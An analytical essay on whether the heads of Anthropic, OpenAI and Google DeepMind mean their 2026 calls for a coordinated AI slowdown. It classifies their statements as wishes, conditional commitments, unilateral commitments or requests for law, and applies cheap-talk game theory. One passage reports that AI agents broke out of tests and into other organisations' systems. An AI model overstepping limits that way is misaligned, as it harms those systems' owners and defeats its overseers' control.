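# Whether AI lab leaders mean their calls for a coordinated slowdown

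## The calls to slow down and four ways to read them

In 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the companies building the most capable AI, publicly said that the work should slow down, provided that rival companies slowed down too or a law made everyone do so. Some people took this as a real offer to coordinate. Others thought the executives were protecting their reputations, advertising their products, or asking for rules that would hurt smaller competitors.

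### Why the companies hurry

A frontier developer, or frontier lab, is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, which can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks in many subjects. Anthropic makes Claude, OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, makes Gemini. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) are usually counted too. The cutoff is a matter of convention. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis would set it using benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, and would exempt start-up and university models that fall below it, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*.

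Work on a new model starts with pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, in which the model learns from a very large dataset. Further training and testing come next, then release. Delaying pretraining therefore tends to delay everything after it.

Companies hurry through these stages because customers pay for the best model and nobody stays ahead for long. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the money side in January 2026 at Davos, the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Switzerland. In the transcript from the World Economic Forum, which runs the meeting, he says that more computing power makes a model more capable, and that more capability brings in more revenue, exponentially in both cases. By his rough figures Anthropic's revenue went from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $10 billion in 2025. OpenAI's came to about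 $20 billion in 2025, three times the year before, according to Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?*

A company that slows down fears losing sales, and also falling behind for good. In a 2023 pitch quoted by Nonzero, Anthropic told potential investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". If that is right, a company that falls behind at the wrong moment might never recover. Leads are also small, as Amodei wrote in November that the American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

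A slowdown looks sensible if every major developer joins, but reckless to any developer acting alone. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, called this a coordination problem, and it is why nearly every call to slow down is conditional on other developers slowing down too.

### Self-improvement, pacing and pauses

The argument for slowing down relies heavily on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. A lab's model writes code and runs experiments for the lab's researchers, so they finish the next model sooner. That model is better at both tasks, so the one after it arrives sooner still.

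Lab leaders disagree about how far this has gone. At Davos, Amodei said that some Anthropic engineers no longer wrote code and only edited what the model produced, though he added that chip supply and training time still slowed the loop. Hassabis was less sure that the loop could close without people. He pointed out that a computer can quickly check a proof or a program, but a claim about a new chemical may need a laboratory. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Business Standard reported that month that OpenAI's position was that the fully autonomous version was not happening, although its agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) could already finish some jobs that take a skilled researcher several days.

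The loop strengthens the case for slowing down, because each faster round leaves less time to work out whether the last model was safe. It also makes stopping alone more frightening, because it could turn a rival's lead of a few months into a much larger one.

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping training altogether. A pause is a temporary halt to a defined activity, such as training or releasing frontier models. Newspapers use the words almost interchangeably, but Amodei distinguishes them. In September he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

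In practice the two overlap, because one way to pace an industry is to pause small parts of it. Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to build its successor. Anthropic has also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, while smaller research projects continue, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Both pause one activity while other work goes on, so anyone who reads that a lab has "paused" needs to know what it stopped and for how long.

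### The calls in order

- May 2023: Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. It asked for no slowdown.
- January 2026: Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, said at Davos that he thought he would support a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing, and in a separate session that a slightly slower pace might be good.
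- June 2026: Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a paper on recursive self-improvement, and raised the option of slowing down.
- July 2026: Hassabis proposed an American standards body that would test frontier models before release and could, if major risks turned up, coordinate a slowdown between labs, as reported in Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*; Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Hassabis, by then DeepMind's chairman, all backed it within nine hours, by the timings of Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.
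- 30 November 2026: Amodei published his second essay, with principles for a federal law, and hours later Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may outstrip people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

Over the summer, before the September calls, AI agents broke out of tests and into other organisations' computer systems. Amodei gives these incidents and the speed-up as his two reasons for changing his mind. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. Extra time would be worth having now, he thinks, because today's models give safety researchers plenty to study.

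That is a coherent account of why the calls came when they did, but other things had also changed. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, calls the timing "impeccable". Public worry had gone mainstream, and on his reading two American companies dominated the frontier, with China too far behind for the West to lose its lead in a slowdown. Speaking out in September 2026 fits both a leader who waited until restraint was useful and one who waited until it required little sacrifice.

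Governments have done little in response. President Trump rejected a slowdown. The labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, notes that there was still no new law eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

### Four readings

On the coordination reading, the calls are real offers to slow down together. The leaders themselves hold this view. The Axios writers came close to it when they ended their article with "Maybe we should believe them", and Alberto chose to take Amodei's worries at face value, partly because he thought he could find flaws in the plan without doubting Amodei's sincerity. On this reading, the leaders attach conditions simply because a company that slows down alone falls behind without reducing the danger.

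On the reputation reading, the calls protect the speaker's standing with staff, investors, the public or future investigators. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others, with American midterm elections 51 days off and legislators eager to act. In January, Quartz had already written that an earlier Amodei essay on AI risk "also reads as a positioning statement". Staff are also part of the audience. Jacob Coxon, a scientist at Anthropic, had resigned shortly before the September essay, warning that the labs were racing to build systems they might not be able to control. In his second essay, Amodei says that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and that rivals took an interest in the practice after hearing about it from candidates they had lost. He presents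 this as a way to raise standards across the industry, but it also means that a reputation for caution helps Anthropic hire.

A more cynical view, the hype reading, is that the warnings are advertising. A warning that a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet within a year also implies that the technology is extraordinarily powerful, and investors may pay more attention to the power than to the danger. Alberto records the view that the September essay was "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO", Anthropic's first public sale of shares. The suspicion is understandable, because when the essay came out, both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing for share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Anthropic listed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most in history by UA.News's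 figures.

On the moat reading, the calls seek rules that protect large incumbents because smaller rivals, and open ones that publish their models for anyone to download, can't afford to comply. Its best-known advocate is David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology and calls this "regulatory capture". His argument is about fixed costs. If every model needs an audit, a large company with one family of models pays for a few audits and spreads the cost over billions in sales, while firms that make many small custom models pay repeatedly for products that earn little. In September he dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that refusing would expose the whole thing as "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, made a national version of the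 charge, that the calls protect the United States and shut out China. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* says Hassabis's exemption for smaller developers sidesteps the accusation. How well it does so depends on which developers are exempt and whether that changes.

These readings can all be true at once. A chief executive may fear the technology, want rivals bound by the same rules, and notice that saying so pleases both staff and shareholders. Evidence for one motive does little to rule out another. Each motive may also matter more at some companies than at others, since Hassabis runs no separately listed firm and Musk has so far done little more than express approval.

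### Belief, willingness and reliability

"Do they mean it?" combines three questions: whether the speaker believes the danger is real, whether the speaker would slow down if others did, and whether the company could be relied on to do so.

Lab leaders can believe in the danger to different degrees. Hassabis wrote in July that even the experts disagree about what will happen. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about advanced AI, was annoyed that Hassabis didn't say how much they disagree. According to Soares, the dispute is over whether the chance of total catastrophe is 5% or at least 50%. The commentator Zvi collected this and similar complaints in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Someone who holds that view can be sincere both in wanting to slow down and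 in refusing to stop, so the refusal alone is weak evidence that the fear is fake.

Willingness is harder to judge because it is seldom tested. At Davos, Amodei said he wished he had Hassabis's longer timeline for the arrival of human-level AI. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, told him that he could just slow down. He replied that adversaries abroad were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. Robert Wright, who writes Nonzero, called Hassabis's support for a universal pause "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expected all the others to agree. Yet Wright thought Amodei was sincere in his wider views, including that democracies should stay ahead of China. On that reading, Amodei's belief is real, but he is willing to slow down only as far as the American lead allows, a limit he stated himself in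 September.

A leader's sincerity does not guarantee that the company is reliable. Hassabis answers to Alphabet. Zvi recounts that Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google on a condition meant to keep its work out of military uses such as autonomous weapons, and that Google later agreed to such uses anyway. Anthropic now has public shareholders. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even though it hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.

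Rivals would also have to be able to check on each other. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI makes serious safety decisions without knowing whether other labs work to comparable standards, and the other labs could presumably say the same of OpenAI. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside safety reviewers who work inside a company with access like an employee's and can report whether it keeps its commitments. These evaluators would help with checking, but they would not give the companies permission to act together. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need the government's support.

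## What each statement commits its speaker to

Knowing exactly what a lab leader offered helps in judging whether the leader is sincere. Saying that a slowdown would be good commits the leader to nothing, while agreeing to let inspectors in is a promise the company can keep without slowing down. Headlines tend to report both as calls to slow down.

### Five questions to ask

These questions work for almost any statement about slowing AI:

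- Who has to move first?
- What triggers the slowdown?
- Which activity slows down?
- Who checks?
- How can the speaker get out of it?

A company that promises to slow down only after every rival has done so can wait indefinitely. A trigger like "if the danger grows" is easier to dispute than a failed test. It also matters which activity the company promises to limit, because a lab can put off training its next model and still sell the current one. If nobody outside the company can check that it has slowed down, rivals have little reason to follow. Nearly every promise also allows the speaker to resume under some condition, even if that condition is only the speaker's own judgment that things are now safe enough.

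No lab leader in 2026 has offered rivals anything as specific as the scheme in Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*. *Coordinated pausing* proposed five steps for frontier developers, starting with tests for dangerous capabilities. Every time a model fails those tests, it triggers a pause.

The leaders' statements fall into four kinds. In a wish, the speaker says what would be good but promises nothing. A conditional commitment is a promise to slow down if named others do so, or if a stated event occurs. A unilateral commitment binds the speaker's own company whatever rivals do. In a request for law, the speaker asks a government to bind everyone. A single essay can contain several kinds, so it makes more sense to classify sentences than whole essays.

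### Wishes and endorsements

At Davos in January, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate for a pause in developing bigger models, to give regulation and society time to catch up, if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause. "I think so," he said. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange. Safety advocates applauded him online.

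Chang had asked what he would advocate, so his yes commits him, at most, to arguing for a pause, and it commits Google to nothing. He went straight on to describe his long-standing hope for an international centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, where the best scientists would take the last steps to human-level AI together. That would mean building the technology carefully and jointly, which isn't quite a pause. He also made the condition harder to meet. Even if the whole West paused, he said, it would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards, so he has no commitment to keep if any large country stays out. His answer expressed a wish, but it is still informative because he could easily have said no.

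The two leaders' remarks on pace in their joint session committed them to even less. Hassabis said a slightly slower pace might be good. In the World Economic Forum transcript, Amodei warned that something could go wrong "if we're all racing and we go so fast that there's no guardrails", but he didn't offer to change his own company's pace.

By September Amodei was calling for a slowdown, and other leaders quickly agreed. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," Altman wrote, adding that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He expressed a wish to slow down but did not say by how much or when. He was more concrete about inspection. Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* reports that he supported giving independent evaluators access to AI systems, and OpenAI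 then made its own commitment to let them in.

The Indian news agency ANI quoted Musk's shorter endorsement as "Dario is right". That leaves open whether Musk meant Amodei was right about the danger, the plan or both, and it doesn't commit his company to anything.

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, indicated in September that no industry-wide slowdown was needed, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat. Any other lab's promise to slow down only if every rival joins in therefore depends on him too.

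### Promises with conditions

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* used conditional language in June, which commentators have described in different ways. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by a programmer, treats it as a pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same, and mocks it as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The Decoder wrote, more mildly, that Anthropic had "considered" a coordinated slowdown. The difference is large because considering a slowdown, unlike pledging one, doesn't really create a commitment that Anthropic could break.

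Even if it was a pledge, its condition means a single holdout would release everyone from it, and Zuckerberg already looks like one. An offer to slow down alongside two or three named competitors would be much easier to test, because those competitors could accept it. The programmer is probably right that Anthropic will never have to act on the June wording. But a company that sincerely thinks it pointless to slow down alone would also insist on others joining, so the condition doesn't reveal whether Anthropic was making an excuse or stating a real worry.

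Two promises in the November essays don't depend on what rivals do. Amodei wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". In the essay OpenAI published the same day, Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than lose human control of the future by building it. They called this a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make.

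Taken literally, these are the strongest promises any of the leaders has made, because each company would give up its main business even if its competitors carried on. But Amodei's promise applies only if Anthropic's beliefs change, and Altman and Brockman's only if OpenAI recognises in advance that it would lose control. Neither company has named a test result or an outside finding that would show its condition had been met. Zvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be built safely, or how he would find out that he was wrong and then stop. OpenAI's statement also does little to set it apart from a less careful lab, because it is hard to picture any company announcing that it would rather build superintelligence and lose control of it.

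### What the companies will do alone

In September, Amodei wrote in bold type that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". In that essay, Anthropic committed only to admitting embedded evaluators, a promise it could keep in full without delaying any model.

The promise is still useful because it assigns the checking to the evaluators, who would look at how the company trains its models as well as at the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, thinks this was the first time a lab had committed to such steps without waiting for others, but calls the steps modest.

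Amodei left the limits on speed to the later steps of his plan. Companies in democratic countries would agree on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", and their governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He did not specify a rate. He hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, while preserving the labs' commercial advantage and the United States' lead. The plan would leave the companies in roughly the same order as before, and he wrote that progress would "still seem fast".

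Anthropic went further on 30 November by slowing some of its own work. It postponed pretraining its next model. It also introduced a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Research on safety, security and alignment (making models behave as people intend) is exempt. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says Anthropic may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

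Anthropic's two-week wait is less than a quarter of 60 days, the shorter of the waits he wants Congress to impose on everyone. The gap fits what he says about coordination, since a company that fears falling behind would wait briefly on its own and longer once its rivals had to do the same. The gap fits equally well with a company wanting credit for a small sacrifice. If OpenAI or Google adopted a similar wait, whether Anthropic then lengthened its own could help show which explanation is right.

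Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original November date for pretraining, will see the new one, or can audit the calendar. That overstates the problem a little. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, assess its models and safety practices, and a team with access like an employee's should be able to find out when a training run started. The programmer's complaint about how the delay ends is harder to answer. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, but it alone decides whether it is satisfied. It also decides which research counts as capabilities work, which has to wait, and which counts as safety work, which doesn't.

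OpenAI's new unilateral step in November was to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Altman and Brockman want to use perplexity in setting shared limits. Like Anthropic's promise in September, this step gives outsiders more information but does not slow AI development.

### Requests for rules

In July, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers under government oversight. Labs would at first submit their models voluntarily for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the American market.

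Hassabis mentioned the slowdown in part of one sentence. He wrote that the arrangement could become stricter if the situation became serious enough, "including coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". He didn't say who would judge it necessary, how long it would last or which stage of development it would cover. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) put this power in its opening sentence, beside the power to screen models. A reader who saw only the news story might take a slowdown for one of the body's main jobs rather than a measure held in reserve. Hassabis also didn't promise that Google would do anything before the body existed.

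Nate Soares complained, in a comment that Zvi collected, that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once the body found a model dangerous. The complaint is slightly unfair, because a model that failed a compulsory test could not go on sale in the United States. But the lab could still use the model internally, including to build the next one. Recursive self-improvement happens through that internal use, so a test before release comes too late to slow it.

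The waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to impose would apply inside the lab. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he also wants the law to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Government agencies or government-licensed outside testers would examine the models. Business Standard notes that he had already asked in June for compulsory testing and for government powers to restrict dangerous releases, so the bigger change by November was the attention to training. These measures fall under the five principles he set out for a federal law, which would bind Anthropic too, but only once Congress passes it.

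Altman and Brockman also want thresholds, and a lab would have to show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each one. For the first threshold, they would look mainly at whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. But they would have the labs agree on the standards among themselves, whereas Amodei would have the law set them, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out. Altman and Brockman gave governments no specific role and named no starting limit, verifier or penalty. OpenAI may well want a law too, but they didn't ask for one in this essay, so the proposal is a wish for common standards.

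Altman more or less admitted that his proposal was unfinished. In a post on X, which NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) prints in full, he called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. He expected the need to monitor and align models to slow progress for now. He also wrote that the question of how much smarter than people AI should be would come "soon", and that society would have to answer it.

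### The statements side by side

| Statement (2026) | Who moves first | Trigger | What slows | Who checks | Way out | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis at Davos, "I think so" | All other big labs | Their willingness to pause | Work on bigger models | Nobody named | Any major holdout | Wish |
| Hassabis and Amodei, Davos panel | Nobody | None | The general pace | Nobody named | No promise made | Wish |
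| Anthropic, June paper | Every rival | Rivals slowing down | AI development | No shared checker yet | One holdout | Conditional commitment at most |
| Hassabis, July essay | US government | A serious enough situation | Development at frontier labs | Standards body | No body, no duty | Request for law |
| Amodei, September: evaluators | Anthropic | None needed | Nothing | Embedded evaluators | Anthropic can end a voluntary scheme | Unilateral commitment |
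| Amodei, September: shared limits | Labs in democracies, with government help | Unstated | Growth in capabilities | Embedded evaluators | No agreement | Wish |
| Altman, September reply | Unstated | Unstated | "The frontier" | Independent evaluators | No promise on pace | Wish |
| Musk, September post | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Nobody named | No promise made | Wish |
| Zuckerberg, September | Nobody | None | Nothing | Nobody | None needed | Rejects a common slowdown |
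| Amodei, November: 14-day wait | Anthropic | Training a model that advances the frontier | Its use in capabilities research | Anthropic; evaluators could look | Anthropic can end the experiment | Unilateral commitment |
| Amodei, November: later pretraining | Anthropic | None needed | Pretraining of the next model | Anthropic; evaluators could look | Anthropic is satisfied | Unilateral commitment |
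| Amodei, November: "we would stop" | Anthropic | Belief that AI can't be safe | Building AI | Anthropic | The belief never changes | Conditional commitment |
| Amodei, November: federal law | Congress | A new frontier model, or a capability threshold | Work on its successor; training or release | Agencies or licensed testers | Congress does nothing | Request for law |
| Altman and Brockman: shared limits | Labs, by agreement | Thresholds without numbers | Progress past each threshold | Nobody named | No agreement | Wish |
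| Altman and Brockman: "rather never build" | OpenAI | Expected loss of human control | Building superintelligence | OpenAI | OpenAI's own judgement | Conditional commitment |
| Altman and Brockman: perplexity figures | OpenAI | None needed | Nothing | Outsiders can't verify them | OpenAI stops publishing | Unilateral commitment |

Anthropic's 14-day wait and later pretraining are the only commitments that slow anything down without depending on a rival, a law or a change of mind. That doesn't make OpenAI less sincere, because it had already stopped some training and evaluation in September, which a table of promises leaves out because OpenAI hadn't promised it first.

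### A pause that bound everyone

Amodei asks for pacing and rejects a pause in the same essay. Those positions are consistent, but he has given different reasons over the years for not slowing down. He thinks slowing down in 2023 made little sense because the models were too weak, and he compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In January 2026 he said the obstacle was that autocracies would carry on. In November he said a pause was infeasible and undesirable because AI will bring great benefits, because he believes it can be built safely, and because authoritarian states must not build it first.

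He says better models have already answered the objection about 2023. A treaty that China verifiably kept would answer the fear of autocracies. No treaty would answer the other two objections, that AI will soon cure diseases and that people can build it safely. If both are true, a full pause is a mistake even if everyone obeys it.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has asked Amodei to say whether he would want a pause that bound everyone. Zvi repeated the request after the November essay, considering it unanswered. He argued that Amodei should say whether he thinks an indefinite pause would be good if it included all the relevant parties, or whether he would oppose it even then. Zvi presumes that Amodei would oppose it. The reasons Amodei gave in November also suggest this, but he has not said so explicitly.

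In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Some safety advocates then asked the labs to publish their views on a pause and the conditions under which they would support one. A lab could say, for instance, that it would pause if a particular competitor agreed to certain terms. A lab that thought it wiser not to comment yet could at least say so and say when it hoped to give an update.

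More than three years later, the labs have answered only in part. Their safety policies make certain work conditional on safeguards. Hassabis has said he would probably advocate a pause that everyone joined, and Amodei and OpenAI have described circumstances in which they would stop or never build. No lab has published an offer that names the competitors who must join, the activity that would stop and the test for starting again.

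There are respectable reasons for keeping quiet about terms, including competition law. Rivals who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. In the discussion of the 2023 request, someone recalled that regulators had raided fashion companies after the companies talked about slowing their seasonal cycles to cut waste. Published terms are also hard to take back, and competitors and governments can see from them how little they need to offer.

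A leader might also expect people to twist the answer. Readers at Astral Codex Ten argued over a post in which a supporter of a mutual pause keeps having to deny that he wants a unilateral one. Several thought the post unfair to opponents, but one wrote that such denials sound like a way to quiet critics before returning to a secret unilateral plan. Others raised problems that a short answer would skip. A pause on training might let China catch up if chip factories kept running, and both governments might sign an agreement while planning to cheat.

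A less flattering explanation is that either answer would upset somebody Anthropic needs. "No, not even if everyone stopped" would disappoint people who joined because of its reputation for caution. "Yes" might worry the shareholders who have just bought into a company whose revenue depends on better models. Amodei can keep both groups by leaving the matter vague, as the reputation reading would predict. The other reasons could also explain his silence, so it doesn't prove that motive.

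Those other reasons are a better excuse for leaving out the terms of a slowdown than for leaving out an opinion on one. A lab that drafts conditions for its competitors needs lawyers and has to think about cheating. But Alexander only wants to know what Amodei would prefer if the cheating problem were solved. Hassabis was asked much the same question at Davos and answered in three words.

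## When words alone can be believed

Game theorists would call Hassabis's answer at Davos "cheap talk", meaning a message that binds nobody and that the sender gives up nothing by sending. Most of what lab leaders said in 2026 about slowing down was also cheap talk, including the promises that nobody can enforce.

The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin argue in *Cheap Talk* (1996), a review of the theory, that cheap talk can deserve belief if the speaker would gain nothing by lying.

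### What a speaker gains by lying

Farrell and Rabin start with a job applicant who knows her own ability and an employer who doesn't. In one version, a demanding job would overwhelm her if her ability is low, and an easy job would bore her if it is high, so she tells the truth and the employer believes her. In another version, the demanding job pays better and the employer can't easily monitor performance, so she wants that job either way and has a reason to lie if her ability is low. She will claim high ability whatever the truth is, so the employer learns nothing from the claim.

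Most real speakers fall somewhere in between, a situation Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled in 1982. In their model, a speaker knows a fact, a listener acts on what the speaker says about it, and the speaker wants the listener to believe something a little different from the truth.

Suppose a lab's chief executive knows how dangerous AI is on a scale from 0 to 1, and wants the public to believe a figure 0.1 higher, perhaps because a frightening product sounds powerful. The public can't take an exact figure at face value. Listeners would subtract 0.1, so the executive would add another 0.1, and so on.

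A rough statement can still be honest. Suppose danger is measured from 0 to 1, every level is equally likely, and an executive wants the public to believe the figure is 0.1 higher than it is. The executive can say "low" when the true figure is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. Listeners will guess the average of each range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". If the true figure is 0.25, the executive wants the public to believe 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so saying "high" would overshoot. If the executive wanted to add 0.25 instead of 0.1, no dividing line would work and the public should ignore the statement. The closer the executive's interests are to the public's, the more detailed a statement can be and still be believed.

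So a lab leader's statement that the danger is serious can be informative even if the leader gains from public alarm. A precise probability from the same person deserves more suspicion. But the model assumes that listeners know which way the speaker wants to mislead them, and by how much, and people disagree about this when the speaker is a lab leader. Some think lab leaders exaggerate the danger to create hype, while Soares thinks Hassabis left out how high some experts consider it to be.

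The mathematics also allows listeners to always treat words alone as noise. Farrell and Rabin find this absurd when people share a language and the speaker has no reason to lie. They say that in practice people start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

### A promise between two rivals

Unlike a warning about danger, which describes a fact, a promise to slow down describes a plan that the speaker can change after seeing how the listener reacts. Farrell and Rabin therefore apply two tests to promises. A promise is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to keep it once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. If two friends want to eat together and one says "I'm off to Eatery 2", the statement passes both tests. The speaker has every reason to go there if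 the friend believes it, and would gain nothing by saying it if heading somewhere else.

Promises between competitors are harder to believe. Suppose two companies each choose, at the same time, whether to slow down or race. The invented numbers below show how good each result is for one of the companies, counting both money and danger.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows** | 4 | 0 |
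| **Company races** | 3 | 2 |

If the rival slows with probability p, slowing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing is therefore the better choice when p is above 2/3.

"We will slow down" is self-committing in this game. If its rival believes the promise, a company expects the rival to slow too, and it then gets 4 for keeping its word and 3 for breaking it. But the promise isn't self-signalling, because a company that secretly intends to race would make it too. That company gets 3 if its rival slows and 2 if its rival races, so it also has a reason to talk the rival into slowing.

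Robert Aumann raised this objection in 1990, using a game with the same structure, the stag hunt. Two hunters do best if they hunt a stag together, but one who hunts it alone gets nothing. Rabbits are a safe catch. In Farrell and Rabin's version, a shared stag is worth 9 to each hunter, and rabbits are worth 8 to a hunter who has them to himself and 7 if both hunt them. A hunter therefore needs to be at least 87.5% sure of the other before choosing the stag. Each gains if the other hunts the stag, so each would urge it whatever he planned to do himself. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes Aumann's conclusion that an agreement to hunt the stag "conveys no information about what the players will do".

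Farrell and Rabin accept that the objection has force but suspect that talking would still help the hunters a good deal. They point out that competition law discourages rivals from discussing prices, even when nothing binds them to what they say, and that experiments generally support this caution. Talking may work because each side learns that the other has noticed the better outcome and is thinking about it. That might be enough to raise a lab's estimate of the chance that its rival will slow from 60% to above two-thirds, but it wouldn't be enough for a lab that thinks its rival is lying.

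### What a sincere wish leaves out

The outcome depends heavily on the 3 in the table, the payoff for racing against a rival that slows. Suppose it is 1 instead, because a lone racer might attract all the public anger and regulation that two racers would have shared. Slowing then becomes a company's best choice once the chance that its rival will slow passes only 40%. A company that intends to race now prefers its rival to race too, because it gets 2 if the rival races and 1 if the rival slows, so it has no reason to promise restraint. The promise is then self-signalling, and the rival can believe it without any enforcement.

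Now suppose a company gets 5 if it races while its rival slows. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, because it yields 5 rather than 4 if the rival slows, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Promises to slow aren't self-committing here, because a company gains by breaking a promise its rival believes. Yet both companies would sincerely prefer mutual slowing, at 4 each, to mutual racing, at 2 each.

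If T is a lab's payoff for racing against a slower rival, and p is the probability that the rival slows, slowing is the best choice when p is above 2/(6 − T). Once T reaches 4, no level of trust makes slowing the better choice. When T is below 2, a promise to slow is self-signalling, meaning that a lab wants its rival to believe the promise only if it plans to keep it.

A leader who says "I wish everyone would slow down" could be telling the truth at any value of T, because the wish only requires preferring 4 to 2. What the company will do depends on T, so the wish can't be used to predict it. Altman may therefore fully mean his agreement with Amodei, and OpenAI may still race.

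Outsiders can't see T, but the companies' statements offer some clues. Anthropic's 2023 claim to investors, that the makers of the best models might soon be too far ahead to catch, implies a very high payoff for racing alone. In a magazine profile excerpted in *Prisoner’s dilemma* (2024), Amodei compared the dilemma to his decision not to release Claude in 2022 and said, "I don’t want us to be in this impossible prisoner’s dilemma." He clearly dislikes the dilemma, but we can't infer from that how Anthropic will act in it.

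### Why a racer might ask for a law

Promises can't get a company to 4 in the T = 5 game, but a change in the payoffs can. Suppose a law imposes a fine of 2.5 on any company that races. Racing now yields 2.5 against a rival that slows and −0.5 against one that races, while slowing still yields 4 or 0. Both companies therefore slow, and each ends up with 4 instead of 2. Each company gains by asking for the fine, even though it would have to pay it if it raced.

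A fine would help even if it were too small to make slowing the best choice whatever the rival does. With a fine of 1.5, a lab does best to slow if the chance that its rival will slow is above one half, so promises can again affect its decision.

This is why a company can race and ask Congress to stop the race without being a hypocrite. Sacks, who dared the labs to go first, took refusal as proof of bad faith. In the T = 5 game, a sincere company would refuse too, because slowing alone gets it 0. But a company that wants a rule only for its competitors would also refuse, since it does best, with 5, when the rival has to slow and it doesn't. We therefore can't tell the two companies apart by their refusal. Their requests for a law don't help either if Congress seems unlikely to act, because asking is then cheap talk as well.

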